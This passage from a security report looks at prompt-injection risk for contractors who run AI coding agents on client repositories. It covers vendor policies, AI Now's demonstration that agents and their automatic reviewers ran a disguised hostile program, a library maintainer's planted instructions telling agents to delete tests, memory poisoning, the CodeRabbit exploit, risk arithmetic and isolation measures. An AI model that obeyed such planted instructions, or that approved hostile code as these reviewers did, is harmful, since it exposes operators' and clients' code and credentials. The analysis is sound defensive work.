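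Google has accepted other prompt injection findings. *From Prompt to Exploit* (Tokarev, 2025) reports two flaws in Gemini CLI, one of them a prompt injection, which Google fixed through its reward programme. Google also patched an Antigravity flaw that let injected instructions bypass Strict Mode, a restrictive security setting, according to *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*. An advisory in GitLab's database describes a change to how Gemini CLI handles folder trust in unattended runs.

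The pattern roughly matches Plaskett's. Google is more likely to treat an attack as a new vulnerability if it breaks a limit the product is supposed to enforce. An injection that makes the agent misuse abilities it already has may count as a known weakness. The pattern is approximate because these few cases come from different products and times.

The "not stated" entries in the table for the other large vendors are not reassuring, because a researcher may find out that a behaviour is intended only after reporting it. In August 2026, Anthropic directed researchers to the reporting platform HackerOne, and its security page contained no exclusion for prompt injection. Cursor gives an email address and no list of exclusions.

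### The dispute over best-effort controls

Vendors have a good reason to publish controls they can't guarantee. As Cursor argues most directly, language models can give different outputs for the same input, so no vendor can promise that a model will always make safe decisions. Cursor therefore combines controls meant to block harmful actions with guidance that makes the model attempt them less often.

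Anthropic's study of approval prompts supports this argument. The prompt was dependable, since every tester saw one for the dangerous command, but the less predictable auto mode classifier stopped far more of those commands than the testers did. A vendor that published only the controls it could guarantee would have left out the classifier, which prevented more harm. If the vendor had guaranteed the classifier, every miss would have broken that guarantee, and the classifier might have had to block many more harmless actions.

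Most of the criticism concerns how users understand these controls. *Exploiting a parsing flaw in Gemini CLI to execute any command* describes a setting meant to stop the agent from using certain tools. Google at first rejected the report as "intended behavior" because users should review custom commands before installing them. The researcher, xplo1t-sec, replied that people download repositories that already contain such commands and rely on the setting as a safety net.

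PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* criticizes Google's response to the risk of data theft, describing it as a disclaimer. Mindgard objects that Antigravity's trust dialog understates what an attack can do. It also argues that the dialog is no real barrier, because users have to accept it to use the product's main features.

Telling users to isolate the agent themselves has drawn criticism as well. Praetorian argues that this leaves developers with all the responsibility for security, and that an ordinary Docker container isn't a security boundary without further hardening. But it also doubts that heavy sandboxing is practical for coding agents, and notes that many experienced Claude Code users turn off permission checks anyway. Better documentation would do little for users who have already decided to accept the risk.

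These critics' evidence comes from individual products and attacks, so it doesn't show how many developers mistake a best-effort control for a guarantee. But the mistake is easy to make when documentation puts the strong wording first. A developer could read the opening of Cursor's business page, which lists command restrictions among the hard boundaries, and stop before the sentence that weakens the claim.

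Vendors could avoid much of the confusion by stating each control's limits next to its description, as Anthropic now does for the project folder. Codewhale goes further by showing which sandbox is in use, or that there is none. The contractor would then not have to infer from a general security page whether any protection was active when the client's tests ran.

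## Why an agent working on client code inherits the risk of every file

When a vendor limits what it promises, the remaining risk stays with the operator, meaning the person or business that runs the agent. For a contractor working on a client's code, the argument that every file adds to this risk goes as follows:

1. The agent acts with its operator's authority.
2. Any file the agent reads can influence what it does.
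3. A client's repository contains text by people whom neither the client nor the operator has vetted.
4. No filter or model removes that influence entirely.
5. The operator therefore bears some risk from each file the agent reads.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. "Some risk" could be as small as one in a billion, and a file that the operator wrote and checked adds no risk. "Bears" means only that the harm would come through the operator's agent. Who would have to pay for that harm depends on contracts.

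### Testing the premises

An honest client may not have written everything in the project. Most clients don't want to attack their own contractor, and Nakibly and Babo point out that an attack in a README requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. They found very few such attacks. But AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* mentions that in 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added undisclosed instructions for coding agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but some other agents did not. A well-meaning client could have copied that library into a project without reading it.

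A private repository has fewer potential attackers, because strangers can't open issues or pull requests in it. But outside text still gets in whenever somebody adds a library, pastes an example from a website or saves a customer's data as test input, and fewer outsiders have had the chance to notice anything odd. If one known person wrote a small project without outside libraries, though, it has no unvetted authors and the risk is close to zero.

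Recent models resisted nearly all the planted instructions in several of the tests described earlier. That makes harmful influence rarer, but an agent has to let files influence it to be useful. For example, it reads the README to find out how to run the project's tests, then acts on what it finds. It has to follow useful guidance while ignoring hostile guidance, and no test shows that any model always does. Even if no attack had succeeded in the 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs tested, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be up to about 4 percent, assuming repeated runs of a scenario always had the same outcome.

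Running the agent in a sandbox is the best way to limit its authority. On a disposable machine with no credentials and no network access, the agent can do far less than its operator could. But the contractor still has to let it change the client's code, and then delivers that code to the client, so a sandbox can greatly reduce the possible loss but not eliminate it.

### An agent asked to check a library

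A cautious contractor can set off an attack just by asking an agent to inspect a client's archive before doing any work on it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed this in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* names the researchers as Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov.

Researchers took a copy of an open-source Python library, added several files, including a hostile program, and asked coding agents to test the library's security. The project's documentation presented the program as one of its routine checks and contained no openly harmful instruction. Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with automatic review both ran the program without asking the user, which could have let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Both the agents and the automatic reviewers meant to catch dangerous actions wrongly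 judged the program safe. The attack needed no project configuration file, hook or external tool server.

The researchers developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. AI Now Institute reports repeated successes but no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

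The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should give untrusted data to an agent that can run arbitrary code or reach a sensitive environment. Followed literally, this would rule out most contract work with coding agents. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, takes the narrower view that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process, with only a classifier to protect them.

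The evidence fits Mahammadli's view better. AI Now Institute argues that sandboxes also have flaws, and cites two past vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox. But its own attack ended once the program had run, and included no attempt to escape a sandbox. The attack shows that agents and their reviewers can misjudge a program, but it does not show that a disposable machine with nothing worth stealing would have failed to contain that program.

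The contractor can still use an agent to inspect the archive if the agent can read files but not run anything. A hostile file could then mislead the agent into giving a wrong report, but the agent could not run the program. Asking the model whether it sees an attack is not enough, since Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both missed the prompt injection when the researchers asked whether the library contained any. The contractor also can't count on a patch, because the attack falls outside both vendors' disclosure policies.

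### How the risk adds up

Let hᵢ be the chance that file i is hostile, and sᵢ the chance that the agent obeys the file if it is. The chance that file i causes trouble is then hᵢsᵢ, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − hᵢsᵢ. If the files are independent of one another, the chance that none of them causes trouble is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one does is

1 − ∏(1 − hᵢsᵢ)

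When every hᵢsᵢ is small, the total risk is close to their sum. Each extra file can only raise the total, but files contribute very unequally. A settings file that the harness acts on automatically has an sᵢ close to 1, because the attack doesn't depend on how the model responds. If an agent would follow the instructions in a hostile README 1 percent of the time, a settings file equally likely to be hostile contributes about 100 times as much risk.

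**Many files, few of them hostile.** Suppose an agent reads 50,000 items by outsiders, and attacks are as common as in the GitHub survey, which found 43 in 142.7 million items. The expected number of attacks is

50,000 × 43 / 142,700,000 ≈ 0.015

so there is about a 1.5 percent chance that the agent meets even one. If it obeyed 19 percent of attacks, like the weakest model in Nakibly and Babo's replay, the chance of a successful attack would be about 0.3 percent.

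That estimate is reasonable for items picked at random from GitHub, but attackers choose their targets. Nakibly and Babo found that more than half of the attacks targeted a maintainer's own agents, such as those that sort issues or review code. A bank's payment software is a more attractive target than a student's exercise, so an average over both does not describe the risk to either one. The survey also did not cover private archives like the contractor's.

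To allow for a targeted attack, let t be the chance that somebody has planted one for this particular client or its contractors. The chance of at least one hostile item is then roughly

t + (1 − t) × 0.015

This gives 2.5 percent if t is 1 percent, and about 11 percent if t is 10 percent, at which point the survey's rate hardly affects the result. Nobody has published a measurement of t, so the contractor has to guess it from what the client does and who might want to harm the client. A targeted attacker can also practise on the same agent beforehand, which raises both sᵢ and hᵢ.

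**A few files, all of them hostile.** Now suppose that ten files are certainly hostile and that the agent obeys each one 5 percent of the time. The formula gives

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An agent that resists 95 percent of attacks would have a 40 percent chance of failing at least once across ten files that each contain an attack, if the outcomes are independent. They may not be, and an average failure rate of 5 percent per file is compatible with any chance from 5 to 50 percent. If all ten files contain the same text, the agent may well obey all of them or none, and the chance of at least one failure would stay at 5 percent. If the agent never obeyed more than one of the ten, the chance would be 50 percent.

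Suppose that in one session out of ten, something about the task makes the agent easy to mislead, and that it then obeys each hostile file half the time. The average for each file is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one failure in a session is only about 10 percent. Fewer sessions have failures, but the failures come in clusters, and an attack that works on one job will probably work on the next. AI Now's attack, for example, carried over to three other models without changes.

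A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't account for files working together. AI Now's attack needed several added files that supported one another, and the researchers say neither part was enough by itself. Testing each file alone could have put every sᵢ near zero and missed the attack. The formula helps show what raises or lowers the risk, but it can't give a reliable probability without measured values for the particular client and agent.

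### What is different about client work

The formula leaves out the size of the loss, which client work tends to increase.

Delivering code as an archive also makes an attack more likely. Unlike a clone, an archive can carry the local Git settings that GitSpawn used, and it has no public page where other users might have reported a problem.

The contractor's computer may also hold credentials for several clients. Suppose there are five, that an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in each client's project, and that a success exposes every credential on the machine. Each client then faces a risk of

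1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

because an attack through any of the five projects would expose all of them. With separate machines and credentials, each client's risk would be 1 percent. On a shared machine, a client with a perfectly clean project still faces a risk from the other four, and probably doesn't know who they are.

An agent's memory can also link one client's work to another's. Some agents save notes about the user's preferences and past decisions for use in later sessions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in an invented user's workspace, where several areas of work shared some behaviour files. Outside content rarely made the agents overwrite their own memory files. But when the researchers planted hostile instructions directly in those files, the instructions could affect both the current session and later ones. The attacks' success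 varied considerably with the model and the attacker's aim.

The contractor is therefore at greater risk from copying a hostile file into the agent's memory themselves than from the agent doing so unprompted. Gadgil and colleagues note that developers often copy instruction files from public repositories. If the contractor liked the client's AGENTS.md and reused it as a general template, the hostile line would be included in the work for every other client. Ordinary software can also write to an agent's memory. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's global memory and a hook, which affected every project on the computer, even after a restart. Anthropic fixed that vulnerability in version 2.1.50.

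Clients usually expect their code to stay confidential, and an agent can put that at risk without any attack. A contractor who uses a hosted model sends parts of the code to the model's provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual plans such as Claude Pro, allow Anthropic to train models on what users submit unless they opt out. Even if they do, Anthropic may still train on material that accompanies feedback or that it has flagged for safety review. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit training on business customers' content. A freelancer's choice of plan could therefore determine whether they keep a promise of confidentiality to a client.

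Finally, the client will run the code the contractor delivers. A backdoor in that code may never harm the contractor's computer, but on the client's servers it could also harm the client's customers.

### CodeRabbit and Qodo

A security failure at CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review proposed code changes, shows how serious the risk from shared credentials can be. In 2025, CodeRabbit advertised that it had a million repositories in review. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how the security company Kudelski Security submitted a single pull request in its own repository and used it to run code on CodeRabbit's production server.

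That server held the key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to read and change their code, so anyone with the key could do the same in about a million repositories, including private ones. An attacker could have copied private code or replaced the programs that projects offer for download. Amiet confirmed the access on a small number of accounts and stopped there.

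The hostile code ran through RuboCop, an ordinary program for checking Ruby code, which could load code from the project it was checking. The attack did not depend on misleading a model. While the code was running on CodeRabbit's own server, the review it posted even included a warning that the submission contained a critical security risk. In the formula, sᵢ was close to 1 for that submission, however well the model recognised attacks.

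According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company normally ran such tools in a sandbox but had mistakenly left RuboCop outside it. Within an hour of receiving Kudelski's report, it had confirmed the problem and disabled RuboCop. It replaced the affected credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It then checked its other services and automated sandbox enforcement. CodeRabbit found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

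Amiet doubts that a service can stop dozens of outside tools from ever running hostile code, and recommends preparing for that by running each tool in isolation, without secrets and with as little network access as possible.

Qodo, another code review service, had the same weakness as CodeRabbit. In January 2026, *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) described flaws that exposed a key with full control of Qodo's Amazon cloud account and could have given an attacker write access to customers' repositories.

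A contractor with five clients has a much smaller version of the same problem. If one login on the contractor's computer opens all five clients' repositories, an attack through any of them could change the code of the other four.

### Who pays for the loss

The standard agreements give the contractor little scope to recover a loss from the agent's vendor. The table covers three vendors, including Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Dates refer to the version or copy of each agreement, where known.

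| Agreement | Promise about performance | Limit on the vendor's liability | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business (November 2026) | None; provided "as is" | Fees for the previous 12 months | Evaluating outputs; third-party claims over inputs |
| Anthropic, individual (October 2025) | None; provided "as is" | Fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater | Responsibility for all inputs and all actions the agent takes |
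| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Will match its documentation in all material respects | Payments for the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Responsibility for all inputs and all use of outputs |
| Anysphere, business (December 2026) | Will perform substantially as documented | Not checked | All risks of running generated code automatically |
| Anysphere, individual | None; provided "as is" | Fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater | The same risks; claims that inputs breach confidentiality |

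A contractor who pays $100 a month could recover at most about $1,200 under Anthropic's business terms, or $600 under its individual terms. A leak of a client's data could easily cost far more. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data. For trial features, the *Service Specific Terms* reduce the limit to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

The vendors offer to cover some third-party claims, but only those about intellectual property. That protection would not apply if the agent leaked a client's passwords.

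The customer's obligations to the vendor can be larger. Anthropic requires business customers to have the rights they need to submit their inputs, and to defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to those inputs. The liability limit does not apply to this duty. On a plain reading, a client's file becomes an input when the harness sends it to the model, even if the agent selected it. If the contractor had no right to share the code and the client sued Anthropic, the contractor might have to pay Anthropic's losses without a cap. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* similarly requires the customer to guarantee that submitting data violates nobody's contract rights.

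The terms for automatic actions are less clear. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf, and for overseeing them appropriately. OpenAI does not specify there whether these features include Codex, which has a separate section about software licences. Anysphere places all the risk of automatic execution on customers who enable it. But recent versions of Cursor run some commands automatically by default, so a customer who never changed the setting could argue that they did not enable it.

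OpenAI and Anysphere promise their business customers a product that works substantially as documented, which gives the wording of their security documentation some legal weight. If a vendor guarantees in its documentation that a control always applies, and it doesn't, a customer has a better claim than if the vendor had called the control best-effort. This gives vendors a financial reason to prefer cautious wording. Anthropic's business terms contain no such promise.

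The client is not a party to these agreements, so what the contractor owes the client depends on their contract with each other and on the applicable law. A contractor could ask for a clause that permits the use of a named agent and states who is responsible if hostile content in the client's files causes damage. Without one, both sides might have a plausible case, because the client supplied the file and the contractor let an agent act on it.

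### What separation changes

The contractor can reduce the chance that a file is hostile (h), the chance that the agent obeys it (s), or the loss if it does. Most forms of separation affect the loss:

| Measure | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One environment per client | Loss: other clients' files and the agent's notes about them are out of reach | Harm to this client |
| One set of limited credentials per client | Loss: a stolen credential opens one client's systems | Misuse of what that credential permits |
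| No network for the agent's commands | Loss: a hostile program can't upload files. Also h, since commands can't fetch new outside text | Harmful edits to the code |
| Review of configuration before the agent starts | h, for files whose s is close to 1 | Text that influences the model |
| Removal of files the job doesn't need | h becomes zero for those files | Everything the agent still has to read |
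| A more resistant model, or screening | s | Attacks that neither recognises |
| Review of the finished changes | Loss: the client is less likely to run a backdoor | Changes that look harmless to the reviewer |

A separate environment for each client is probably the best place to start, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Each environment needs its own credentials and memory. Separate virtual machines give little protection if the contractor copies the same master key and notes into each one. In the earlier example with five clients, full separation would reduce each client's risk from 4.9 to 1 percent, even though each attack would be just as likely to succeed.

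If the project has to download libraries, the contractor can install them in the same isolated environment before adding any credentials, then turn off network access for the agent's commands. A hosted agent still has to exchange text with the model's provider, so the block has to apply to the commands without cutting off the harness.

Reviewing configuration is worth the effort because only a small part of a project can run before the agent has read anything. The contractor should do this in a plain text editor, since an agent or a full development environment might act on the configuration when it opens the folder. The review should include the `.git` folder if the archive has one. It would be better for the client to let the contractor clone the repository, because cloning doesn't copy the client's local Git settings. The contractor would still have to review the project's hooks, editor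 tasks and instruction files, which a clone includes.
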